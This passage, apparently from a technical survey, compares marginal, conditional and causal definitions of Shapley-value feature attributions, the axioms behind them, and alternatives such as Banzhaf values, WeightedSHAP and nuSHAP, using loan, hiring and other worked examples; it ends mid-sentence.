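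The marginal and conditional definitions agree when the features are independent of each other, so the dispute between them is about correlated features. The terminology is confusing because many papers call the marginal definition "interventional", for a reason explained below.

### Quantitative Input Influence

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) introduced Quantitative Input Influence (QII), an early measure that works by intervening on a model's inputs. The paper's main example is a moving company that uses a model to choose whom to hire. The model's inputs include each applicant's sex and ability to lift heavy weights. These two features are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions, so correlations alone can't show whether the model discriminates by sex or selects for strength. The difference matters legally because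 a moving company may have a legitimate need for strong employees.

Suppose the model approves 20 percent of women. An analyst replaces every woman's recorded sex with a random value, and the number of approvals stays the same. Replacing their lifting ability with random values raises women's hiring by 20 percent. The analyst concludes that lifting ability influences the decisions about women more than sex does.

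This is the unary version of QII. For a quantity of interest $Q$, such as the share of women hired, the influence of feature $i$ is

$$\iota(i)=Q(X)-Q(X_{-i}U_i),$$

where $X_{-i}U_i$ is the input with feature $i$ replaced by an independent random draw. $Q$ can also be one person's outcome or the gap between two groups' hiring rates.

Changing one feature at a time misses joint effects, as the "1 OR 1" example in the first section showed. Datta and colleagues found that this was common in a model fitted to American income data, where more than half of 19,537 people had a unary influence of zero for every feature.

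The set version therefore replaces a set of features at once, drawing their new values together: $\iota(S)=Q(X)-Q(X_{-S}U_S)$. The marginal version measures how much the influence grows when feature $i$ joins an already randomised set $S$: $\iota(S\cup\{i\})-\iota(S)$. (This "marginal" refers to a marginal contribution, not a marginal distribution.) Datta and colleagues average these contributions with the Shapley value, so for a single case their measure amounts to Shapley values with the marginal payoff. The original paper defines the set version as drawing the absent features together, but Merrick and Taly describe QII as drawing each one separately, which would also break the correlations among them.

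### A redundant feature in the loan model

The marginal and conditional definitions can differ widely, as they do for the loan model from the first section. Its score is $40+20A+10B+20AB$, where $A$ is a steady income and $B$ is savings. The model receives the postcode group, $C$, but doesn't use it.

Suppose that half of all applicants have a steady income and half have savings, independently of each other. Suppose also that $C$ always equals $A$, so that everyone with a steady income lives in the postcode group and nobody else does. The average score is then 60. An applicant with $A=B=C=1$ scores 90, so the difference to explain is 30 points.

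| Features present | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 15 | 15 |
| B | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 15 |
| A, B | 30 | 30 |
| A, C | 15 | 15 |
| B, C | 10 | 30 |
| A, B, C | 30 | 30 |

The columns differ only in the two rows where the postcode is present and the income is absent. Overwriting applicants' postcodes never changes their scores, so the marginal payoff of $C$ alone is 0. But applicants who really live in the postcode group all have steady incomes and score 75 on average, so the conditional payoff is 15.

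| Feature | Marginal attribution | Conditional attribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| steady income (A) | 17.5 | 8.33 |
| savings (B) | 12.5 | 13.33 |
| postcode group (C) | 0 | 8.33 |
| total | 30 | 30 |

Under the marginal definition, a steady income adds 15 points if it comes before savings and 20 if it comes after, for an average of 17.5. Under the conditional definition, it adds nothing when it comes after the postcode, because the postcode has already revealed it. That happens in half of the orders, so income and postcode get equal credit. Savings become the most important feature, and the postcode gets more than a quarter of the total even though the model never uses it.

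### The case against marginal sampling

The marginal definition gives the model inputs that could never occur. To compute the payoff of $C$ alone, it creates applicants who live in the postcode group but have no steady income, and no such people exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2020) shows that, on census data, the method can combine "never married" with "husband". Elizabeth Kumar and three colleagues make the same objection in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. If a dataset's third feature is always the product of the first two, almost any random value for the third produces an input unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's output for that input has little to do with what it learned, but still affects the attribution.

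In the loan model the impossible applicants do no harm, because the model ignores $C$. But consider a model with the score

$$40-80A+10B+20AB+100C.$$

Since $C$ always equals $A$, the terms $-80A$ and $100C$ combine to $20A$, and every real applicant gets the same score as before. The marginal attributions are now −32.5 for steady income, 12.5 for savings and 50 for the postcode, which makes it seem that a steady income hurt the applicant badly. The conditional attributions stay at 8.33, 13.33 and 8.33, because they average only over real applicants. Both models fit the training data equally well, so a fitting procedure could in principle produce either.

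In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn that assuming that features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They extend SHAP's algorithm to estimate conditional payoffs. Unrealistic inputs also let a model's builders hide discrimination. In a demonstration cited by Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues, Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP's algorithm generates, so the attributions suggest that the models are fair.

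Supporters of the marginal definition can reply that the −80 and the 100 are facts about the second model. Someone with a steady income who applied from another postcode would lose 100 points, and a bank that expects its applicants to change should want to know this. But it doesn't help the applicant who asked, because it concerns people unlike any who have applied so far.

### The case against conditioning

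Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, think the conditional definition measures the wrong thing. They consider a program that returns its first input and ignores its second. The inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output exceeds its average by 1/2, and the conditional definition splits this equally, giving each input 1/4, even though the second has no effect on the output.

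Their argument separates the features of a person from the numbers that someone types into the program. A person's income may depend on where they live, but anyone can type in a different postcode and leave the income as it was. If the question is what causes the program's output, then the relevant intervention is on the typed numbers, and setting some of them has no effect on the distribution of the rest. In that system,

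$$E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],$$

which is the marginal definition. That is why people call it interventional. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was right and their official definition wrong, and that researchers who estimated the conditional payoffs more accurately were making SHAP worse.

One of Shapley's conditions gives no credit to a player who never contributes. An unused feature can still get credit because the condition applies to the payoff function, not the model. In the conditional column of the table, the postcode changes the payoff even though it never changes a score.

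Crediting features that a model doesn't use can conceal discrimination. Merrick and Taly use a version of the moving company example in which 90 percent of applicants are men, half of all applicants are good lifters, and every good lifter is a man. The model hires all the men and none of the women. For a man who is a good lifter, the conditional definition gives 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting ability. The marginal definition gives 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting ability, so a company that wanted to defend the model would prefer the conditional numbers.

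Sundararajan and Najmi found further problems when they computed conditional payoffs directly from data, by averaging over the cases that match on the features present. If none of a case's values occurs elsewhere in the data, every coalition matches only the case itself. Whichever feature joins first gets the whole gap, so all the features get equal credit, whatever the model does. They tried this on a linear model of diabetes that used only three of its ten features. The other seven got credit too, and after Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten got equal credit. Counting near matches helps, but the results then depend on how near a match has to be.

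Conditioning can reverse the apparent direction of a feature's effect. Suppose the output is $100x+y$ and the pair $(x, y)$ is equally likely to be (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). Increasing $y$ always increases the output. Yet the credit for $y$ is about 16 in the case (1, 0) and about −8 in the case (1, 1), because $y=0$ occurs only when $x=1$, so learning that $y=0$ raises the expected output.

Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues add that conditional attributions depend on which features the analyst lists. If we leave the postcode out of the loan example, the conditional attributions are 17.5 for steady income and 12.5 for savings. If we include it, income gets 8.33, and income and postcode together get 16.67. The model's scores are the same in both cases, but two auditors with different lists would report different results. Kumar and colleagues also object to the unrealistic inputs of the marginal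 definition, so they call the choice between the two definitions a catch-22.

Giving credit to a feature the model does not use, which these authors treat as a defect, is sometimes useful. American lenders once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining, and a model that never receives an applicant's race can reproduce the effect through features correlated with race. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, it received conditional credit although the model did not include it. They suggest using this to detect a model's hidden reliance on a sensitive feature, but acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis could also find the features that stand in for it.

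An auditor can't use conditional attributions to determine which of two correlated features the model uses. If we replace $A$ with $C$ throughout the loan formula, the bank scores people on their postcodes, but all three conditional attributions stay the same. Under the marginal definition, the 17.5 points move from income to postcode.

### Using causal knowledge

Frye and colleagues accept the conditional definition but object to splitting credit equally between features that carry the same information. If one causes the other, they argue, we might prefer to credit the cause. Their asymmetric Shapley values replace the equal average over orders with a weighted one:

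$$\phi_i=\sum_\pi w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{$i$ and the features before it in }\pi)-v(\text{the features before $i$ in }\pi)\bigr].$$

The weights $w(\pi)$ sum to 1 and are zero for orders that put a known effect before its cause. The analyst doesn't need a full causal model, since even one known cause rules out some orders.

Suppose living in the postcode group causes people to have steady incomes, perhaps because the area is near a large employer. Only the orders with $C$ (postcode) before $A$ (steady income) count, and the attributions are 16.67 for postcode, 13.33 for savings and 0 for steady income. The postcode gets all the credit for income, even though the model doesn't use the postcode. If income instead determines where people live, the attributions for income and postcode swap.

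With equal weights on the allowed orders, this approach doesn't quite remove the problem Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues raise about redundant features, though they say it would. Savings get 13.33 points when the postcode is on the list and 12.5 when it isn't.

The reverse ordering is useful for studying discrimination. Men and women may apply to university departments at different rates, and some departments are harder to get into. If we regard the choice of department as a fair reason for a difference in admissions, we can add department before sex. The credit for sex then measures the influence that the choice of department doesn't account for.

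Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the payoff instead, using the causal definition. In the loan example, the result depends on why income and postcode go together:

| Reason that A and C are always equal | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| postcode causes steady income | 8.33 | 13.33 | 8.33 |
| steady income causes postcode | 17.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
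| something else causes both | 17.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

If the postcode causes income, moving someone into the area raises their expected score, and the causal payoffs match the conditional ones. In the other two cases, moving doesn't change anyone's income, and the causal payoffs match the marginal ones. The data are identical in all three cases, so choosing the right row requires outside knowledge.

Heskes and colleagues also split each contribution into a direct effect, from replacing the feature's random value with its actual one, and an indirect effect, from the resulting change in the other features. The postcode's 8.33 in the top row is entirely indirect. Marginal attributions contain only direct effects, and Heskes and colleagues think this makes them poor explanations, because they assign zero to a root cause that acts only through other features.

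Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a model of bicycle rentals in Washington. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Thirteen degrees is cool for October and mild for December. The marginal values were nearly the same on both days and attributed almost everything to temperature. The asymmetric values emphasised the season, and the causal values divided the credit between season and temperature. They find the causal explanation the most natural, but they didn't test this on users.

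They also criticise asymmetric values for being unstable. For example, a model might return 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first feature comes before the second, although neither affects the other, the asymmetric values change to 0 and 1/2, while the causal values stay the same.

Janzing and colleagues can accept all of this because their question is different. They study what the program does with the numbers it receives, while Heskes and colleagues study how changes in the world affect its output.

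### Learned graphs and edges

Few people who need an attribution have a causal model of their data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn one with the PC algorithm, a standard procedure that infers a graph of causes from patterns of dependence. It then calculates payoffs by intervening in the graph, discounts each feature's value by the estimated strength of its causal paths to the outcome, and rescales the results. The graph is the method's weak point. Frye and colleagues note that methods of learning causal graphs vary greatly in performance, and no method could learn from the loan data whether income or postcode came first.

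Even with a correct graph, causal Shapley values involve some strange interventions. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) points out that they still credit an effect for what it inherited from its cause, because in some orders the effect joins the coalition while the cause is unset. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, try to fix this by giving credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of its features. If $X_1$ influences $X_2$ and both influence the output, the graph has three arrows. Each joins the coalition separately, and an arrow into $X_2$ must join before any arrow out of it. A feature's attribution is the total credit given to the arrows that leave it.

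In their example, $X_1$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus another such number, and the output is the larger of $X_1$ and $X_2$. When $X_1=1$ and $X_2=2$, ordinary causal Shapley values give 3/4 to $X_1$ and 5/4 to $X_2$, while the arrow method gives 3/2 and 1/2. Sun and colleagues prefer the second result because half of $X_2$'s value came from $X_1$.

These figures mix two definitions of absence. The calculation starts from an output of 0, which assumes a baseline of zeros, but then averages over random values for the part of $X_2$ that doesn't come from $X_1$. If we use averages throughout, the starting output is 1, the ordinary values become 1/4 and 3/4, and the arrow values become 1/2 and 1/2. The equal split seems right to me, since $X_1$ and $X_2$'s own part are both 1/2 above their averages. The method still passes inherited credit back to its source, but the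 example overstates how much. The method also requires the whole causal graph.

### Matching the definition to the question

Chen and colleagues argue that neither the marginal nor the conditional definition is right in general. They call marginal attributions "true to the model" and conditional ones "true to the data". They tested their argument on two tasks.

For the first, they trained a linear model to predict the log-odds of default on Lending Club loans. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was bound to happen because, in a linear model, a feature's marginal attribution is its coefficient times its distance from the average, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the output changes when that feature moves to the average. The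 test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without changing the rest.

The second test is more informative. Chen and colleagues used gene activity in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a type of linear model that tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group. Ranking genes by their conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by their marginal ones, because the model had left out some of the genes that affected the response. A biologist choosing genes to test in the laboratory wants to find those genes whether or not the model used them. But Chen and colleagues also found that a different type of linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, accounted for the correlations without conditional payoffs.

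The choice of definition then depends roughly on what the person wants to know:

| Question | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Why did this case get a different output from that one? | baseline |
| Which inputs does the model respond to? | marginal |
| What does each feature reveal about the output, whether or not the model uses it? | conditional |
| How would the output change if the feature changed in the world, with its knock-on effects? | causal |

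A lender's reasons for refusing credit call for the baseline or marginal definition, because a conditional attribution could name a feature that the model ignores, and Regulation B doesn't allow such a feature as a reason. An applicant who wants to know how changing jobs or moving house would affect the decision is asking a causal question, which can be answered with a marginal attribution only if the change doesn't affect her other features.

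The definition also determines what a zero means, as *Null importance* (2026) stresses. A feature that the model ignores always gets zero under the marginal definition. Under the conditional definition, it gets zero if it reveals nothing about the output beyond what the other features present already reveal, and under the causal definition if changing it would have no effect on the expected output. (Effects of opposite sign can also cancel to zero under any of them.)

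An auditor who suspects redlining can learn more from two definitions than from one. In the loan example, the postcode's conditional credit of 8.33 shows that it carries information about scores, while its marginal credit of 0 suggests that the model doesn't use it. The auditor can check whether the model uses it by changing applicants' postcodes and seeing whether any score changes. Whether the link between postcodes and scores is unfair depends partly on why people with steady incomes live where they do, and the auditor can't learn that from either number.

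## Combining a feature's effects across coalitions

Once a lender has decided how to treat absent features, every coalition has a payoff, and adding a feature can change that payoff by a different amount in each coalition. With 20 features, each feature can join 524,288 coalitions. An attribution reduces all these marginal contributions to a single number. In the loan model from the first section, with a baseline of zeros, a steady income adds 20 points without savings and 40 with them, and its Shapley value is the average, 30. Many other averages are possible, but the Shapley value is usually justified as the only rule that satisfies a particular set of four axioms.

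### From the axioms to the Shapley value

The axioms are conditions on a rule that takes a payoff function and gives each feature a value:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the payoff of all the features together.
- Symmetry: two features get equal values if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a feature gets zero if it never changes the payoff of any coalition.
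- Additivity: if a payoff function is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values for those two.

To see why only one rule fits, we can break a payoff function into parts, one for each coalition. The size of a coalition's part is its dividend, an idea from the economist John Harsanyi. It is whatever remains of the coalition's payoff after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, give the formula, which for a payoff function with $v(\emptyset)=0$ is

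$$d(T)=v(T)-\sum_{R\subsetneq T}d(R)=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,v(R).$$

In the loan model, the dividend is 20 for a steady income, 10 for savings, and 50 − 20 − 10 = 20 for the two together. Every coalition that includes the postcode has a dividend of 0.

Now consider the part for one coalition $T$ on its own. It pays $d(T)$ when all the members of $T$ are present and nothing otherwise. Features outside $T$ never affect this payment, so by the null-player axiom they get nothing. The members of $T$ all affect it in the same way, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency the shares add up to $d(T)$. Additivity then lets us sum each feature's shares over all the parts:

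$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{d(T)}{|T|}.$$

This is the shortcut from the first section, which gave 30 points to a steady income and 20 to savings.

As *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* points out, the Shapley value is unique only because it satisfies all the axioms at once. Without symmetry, we could credit each feature with its marginal contribution in one fixed order. Without the null-player axiom, we could split the total equally among all the features. Without additivity, we could split it equally among the features that ever change a payoff. Without efficiency, we could use the Banzhaf value. The argument from uniqueness is therefore only as strong as the case for the least justified axiom.

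### Do the axioms suit features?

The null-player axiom gives zero credit to a feature that does nothing, as an explanation should. But, as the previous section showed, an unused postcode can still get credit under the conditional definition of absence. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) counts this against Shapley values, because a scientist who uses them to select features may keep irrelevant ones. The axiom also doesn't guarantee that a feature with zero credit does nothing. Such a feature may do a great deal, as an example below shows.

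Symmetry is reasonable when the analyst has no other information about the features. Frye and colleagues drop it when they know that one feature causes another.

Additivity is harder to justify, but it is convenient. For a random forest, software can attribute each tree's output separately and average the results. In a similar example from *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), each feature's value for two pooled datasets is the sum of its values for the separate datasets. For utility functions whose terms each involve at most two criteria, Grabisch and Labreuche use additivity to calculate importance term by term, which takes a number of steps proportional to $n^2$ rather than exponential in $n$.

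None of this makes the resulting split fair. In the proof, additivity lets us divide the 20 points for having both income and savings without considering the two features' other effects. Someone might prefer to divide them 2 to 1, because a steady income is worth 20 points by itself and savings are worth 10. Income would then get 33.3 points and savings 16.7. This rule gives equal values to interchangeable features and nothing to useless ones, and its values add up to 50, so only additivity rules it out. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, see no clear reason to expect importance to be additive, particularly when features interact.

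The economist Peyton Young found a better argument for the Shapley value, and *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) applies his version of the axioms to features. It keeps efficiency and symmetry and replaces the other two axioms with marginality, which requires that a feature get the same value under two payoff functions if it makes the same marginal contributions under both. Again, only the Shapley value satisfies all the axioms. The 2-to-1 rule violates marginality because the credit for savings would change if the bank changed what a steady income is worth by itself, even if the effect of savings stayed the same. It seems reasonable for a feature's credit to depend only on what that feature does, and this is probably the best reason to prefer the Shapley value to other rules that satisfy efficiency.

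Researchers disagree about the remaining axiom, efficiency. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider it the only axiom that matters for explaining models, because it ties the attributions to the output being explained. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, argue for dropping it. People often use attributions only to rank features, and multiplying all the values by ten would leave the ranking unchanged.

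Both are right, but about different uses. A bank needs numbers that sum to 50 if it wants to account for a 50-point gap, but not if it only has to name the four main reasons for a refusal. But Kwon and Zou's argument shows only that a ranking doesn't need efficiency. Anyone who gives up efficiency still has to say which of the many other rules ranks features better.

Verdinelli and Wasserman also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. The value is an average over the orders in which features can join a coalition. Like the 30 points in the loan model, it need not match any change in an applicant's score.

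### Other ways to average

The Banzhaf value, which the first section described for committees, gives equal weight to every coalition a feature could join:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The Banzhaf value agrees with the Shapley value on the loan model, and whenever interactions involve no more than two features. Suppose that three features matter only jointly, so that the payoff is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature contributes only if the other two are already there. That is true in a third of the orders, so the Shapley values are 1/3 each. It is true of only one of the four coalitions the feature could join, so the Banzhaf values are 1/4 each and add up to 3/4. If ten features matter only jointly, each has a Shapley value of 1/10 and a Banzhaf value of 1/512. Rescaling the Banzhaf values would make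 them add up to the total payoff, but would break additivity.

When there are many features, the Banzhaf value depends almost entirely on medium-sized coalitions. With 100 features, more than nine in ten of the coalitions that a feature could join contain between 40 and 60 others. The Shapley value gives the same weight to each size of coalition. If $\Delta_j(i)$ is the average marginal contribution of feature $i$ to coalitions of $j-1$ other features, then

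$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Delta_j(i).$$

Kwon and Zou object to this equal treatment of sizes, because a feature's effect may be much more informative in coalitions of some sizes than in others. WeightedSHAP replaces $1/n$ with weights $w_j$ that sum to 1, and chooses the weights that do best on a test the user picks. Game theorists call the resulting values semivalues, which satisfy all the axioms except efficiency.

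The test in Kwon and Zou's experiments ranks the features by the size of their attributions, reveals them one at a time from the top, and adds up how far the expected output is from the actual output at each step. In one of their examples, the model is $1.5x_1+x_2$, and both features have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with each other. For the input (1, −2), the output is −0.5 and the Shapley values are 2.7 and −3.2, so $x_2$ ranks first. But the expected output given only $x_2$ is −3.8, which is 3.3 too low, and given only $x_1$ it is 2.1, which is 2.6 too high. By this test, $x_1$ should rank first because it leaves the smaller error.

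They call this a mistake, which is a little harsh, because the Shapley value measures how far a feature pushes the expected output, and $x_2$ pushes it further. Their test instead measures how close the feature brings that output to the right answer.

With 100 features, the same correlation and a linear model, the total error was 1.65 for the Shapley ranking and 0.77 for WeightedSHAP. Using only each feature's contribution when it joins last gave 1.49, but Kwon and Zou found that this contribution was the hardest to estimate accurately. WeightedSHAP again had the lowest errors on eight real datasets, as expected, since it chose from 13 sets of weights, including Shapley's, to minimise that error. A fairer test was how accurately the model predicted the true outcomes from the top-ranked features. On a dataset about aircraft wings, WeightedSHAP's top ten features gave a mean squared error of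 0.53, which the Shapley ranking didn't reach with any number of features. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate attributions, so a user with a different aim would need different weights.

Other rules keep the total but change how features share it. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe two families. Rules in the Weber set can draw the order in which features join from any probability distribution, and the Shapley value makes all orders equally likely. Frye and colleagues' asymmetric values also belong to this family. Rules in the Harsanyi set can divide each dividend among the coalition's members in any proportions, and the Shapley value divides every dividend equally. In the loan model, both families allow steady income anything from 20 to 40 points, with the rest of the 50 going to savings, so efficiency alone doesn't determine the attribution.

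Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend putting more effort into the payoff function, because no averaging rule can correct a badly chosen one. One of their own examples suggests that this claim is too strong. The example divides the variance of the output $X_1+X_2$ among three features. The model ignores the third feature, which has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$. The Shapley values are 0.34, 0.50 and 0.16, so the ignored feature gets credit for 16 percent of the variance. With the same payoff function, a rule that Herin and colleagues based on proportional sharing gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

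*Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) goes further by looking for a transformation of the payoffs that makes them add up. Suppose three people share a taxi along one route, and would have paid 1, 2 and 3 if they had travelled alone. The fare for any group is the largest of its members' fares. The Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, because all three share the fare for the first unit of distance, two share the next, and one pays for the last. The transformation can instead recover numbers close to 1, 2 and 3, which describe the passengers better but no longer sum to the group's fare of 3. Because the method applies the same increasing transformation to every coalition, it can't fit a model in which one pair of features is worth more than the sum of its parts while an otherwise identical pair is worth less.

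### When a feature's effects cancel

Any average of positive and negative contributions can be zero. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes-or-no features. The model outputs 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, it outputs −1/2 if $x_2=0$ and 3/2 if $x_2=1$.

The case to explain is (1, 1), with an output of 1. Changing $x_2$ alone leaves the output unchanged, while changing $x_1$ alone raises it to 3/2. If the four possible inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are 0 for $x_1$ and 1/4 for $x_2$, although one would expect $x_1$ to get all the credit.

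The average output is 3/4. It is 1 among inputs with $x_1=1$, and 5/4 among inputs with $x_2=1$.

| Order of joining | Expected output | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 3/4, 1, 1 | +1/4 | 0 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 3/4, 5/4, 1 | −1/4 | +1/2 |
| average | | 0 | 1/4 |

$x_1$ raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1 when it joins first and lowers it from 5/4 to 1 when it joins second. The two effects cancel, even though $x_1$ matters in both orders.

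These values can be made arbitrarily misleading. In *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) replace −1/2 and 3/2 with $1-6\alpha$ and $1+2\alpha$. The value of $x_1$ is then always 0 and that of $x_2$ is $\alpha$. With $\alpha=10$, $x_2$ has a value of 10, although changing it alone still can't change the output. Létoffé and colleagues have also constructed continuous models with the same problem, so it doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

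The example contradicts something that early advocates of the method believed. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that the axioms ensure that the contributions reflect any effect a feature might have on the output. Here $x_1$ has an effect and its contribution is zero. (Effects can cancel between cases too, which the next section covers, and a later section considers how little an attribution can guarantee in general.)

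A defender of Shapley values can reply that both numbers correctly describe how the features account for the output's departure from its average. The output is 1/4 above average. Someone who learns only that $x_2=1$ should raise their estimate of the output by 1/2. Learning $x_1$ can raise or lower the estimate, depending on what one already knows, and these changes average to zero.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, consider whether Shapley values measure something other than a feature's relevance to the prediction. They answer that any meaning they can imagine for the values would mislead users. That claim is too strong, because the average departure from the mean is a clear enough meaning. But their complaint is fair if an applicant reads a zero as "this made no difference".

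Grabisch and Labreuche faced a similar problem with their model of comfort in a room, where the good and bad effects of higher temperatures can average out to about zero. They keep the signed index, which averages these effects, as a measure of the overall trend, and add an absolute index that sums the sizes of the effects regardless of sign. They regard both as useful to people who know what each one measures.

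In the two-feature model, averaging the size of the effect and ignoring its sign gives $x_1$ a score of 1/4. This reveals its influence but does not distinguish it from $x_2$, which also gets 1/4. Comparing the case with a single input works better. Against (0, 1), $x_1$ gets −1/2 and $x_2$ gets 0. However, against (0, 0) they get 1/2 and 1, so the user has to know which input to compare against.

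### Credit for guaranteeing the output

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva attribute the problem to the payoff function and keep the Shapley formula. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), they give a coalition a payoff of 1 if fixing its features guarantees the output regardless of the other features' values, and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature model, fixing $x_1=1$ guarantees an output of 1, but fixing $x_2=1$ doesn't. Coalitions that contain $x_1$ therefore have a payoff of 1 and the others have 0, so $x_1$ gets a value of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0.

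This payoff comes from a branch of research that explains outputs with logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the output but would no longer do so if any feature were removed. For models with numerical outputs, the user can choose how close two outputs must be to count as the same. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features whose values someone could change to get a different output. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, since otherwise someone could change the output without changing the features that guarantee it.

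*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a small decision tree with four yes-or-no features. For the case (0, 0, 1, 1), the abductive explanations are {1, 4} and {3, 4}, so feature 2 is irrelevant. A coalition has a payoff of 1 if it contains feature 4 and at least one of features 1 and 3. This game has the same structure as the committee in the first section, with feature 4 as the chair, so the corrected values are 2/3 for feature 4, 1/6 each for features 1 and 3, and 0 for feature 2.

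With this payoff, a feature gets a value of zero if and only if it is irrelevant. Adding a feature to a coalition can create a guarantee but never remove one, so no contribution is negative and contributions can't cancel out. Relabeling the outputs doesn't change the values, so they also work for classes with no natural order, such as types of flower, where an average output makes no sense.

However, these values contain much less information. In the loan model, only applicants with both a steady income and savings score 90, so the two features get 1/2 each. The values don't show that losing the income would lower the score by 40 points and losing the savings by only 30, or that both features raised the score. The guarantee must also hold for every possible input. If fixing some features determines the output for all but one of a million inputs, they get no credit as a coalition, even if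 that one input could never occur.

The corrected values are also hard to compute. Létoffé and colleagues know of no fast exact algorithm, so their program, nuSHAP, estimates the values by drawing random orders of the features and counting how often each feature completes a guarantee. Checking a guarantee against every possible input takes too long for complicated models, so nuSHAP checks it against a sample. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé describe the results as accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model.

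Relying on a sample can give credit to an irrelevant feature. Suppose the sample for the two-feature model leaves out (0, 1). The only remaining input with $x_2=1$ is the case itself, so fixing $x_2$ now seems to guarantee the output, and both features get 1/2 even though $x_2$ is irrelevant. Data with many features always lack most of the possible inputs, and the resulting problem is similar to the one Sundararajan and Najmi had with averaging over matching cases. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé write that nuSHAP is "guaranteed not to mislead", but the guarantee covers only the sample.

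The three researchers compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They explained 50 cases from each tabular dataset and 20 digits, and gave nuSHAP the same sampled inputs that SHAP had used. For each case, they compared the two methods' lists of top five features using rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top of the lists and is 0 when they have nothing in common.

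| Dataset | Number of features | Average overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iris (flowers) | 4 | 0.84 |
| mux6 (a logic function) | 6 | 0.70 |
| spambase (emails) | 57 | 0.41 |
| adult (incomes) | 14 | 0.37 |
| coil2000 (insurance customers) | 85 | 0.05 |
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 0.00 |

The bottom of the table supports Létoffé and colleagues' conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the two methods, but the top does not. The overlap can't reach 1 with these settings, though they find it surprising that it never did. Identical lists of five score 0.97, and identical lists of four score 0.94. The best-matched cases in mux6 and iris reached those scores, so the methods sometimes agreed completely.

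The two rankings measure different things, departure from the average and guaranteeing the output, so they should sometimes differ, and low overlap doesn't show which one is wrong. The experiment does show that the choice between them matters in practice, especially when there are many features. nuSHAP was faster on six of the eleven datasets (49 seconds per digit instead of 281), although it reused inputs that SHAP had already generated.

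### Reporting interactions separately

Another solution is to use more than one number per feature. Decision analysts did this long before the Shapley value was adopted in machine learning, because they needed to describe criteria that overlap or reinforce each other.

Their main tool was the Choquet integral, a weighted average with a weight $\mu$ for every set of criteria as well as for each criterion. Suppose a patrol ranks ships on suspicion of drug smuggling and suspicion of human smuggling. Each suspicion alone has a weight of 0.6. The two together have a weight of 1, less than the sum of 1.2, because they overlap. A ship scores 1 for drug smuggling and 0.5 for human smuggling. It scores at least 0.5 on both criteria, which contributes 0.5 × 1. The remaining 0.5 is for drug smuggling alone and contributes 0.5 × 0.6, for a total of 0.8.

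When no interaction involves more than two criteria, Grabisch and Labreuche write the Choquet integral as

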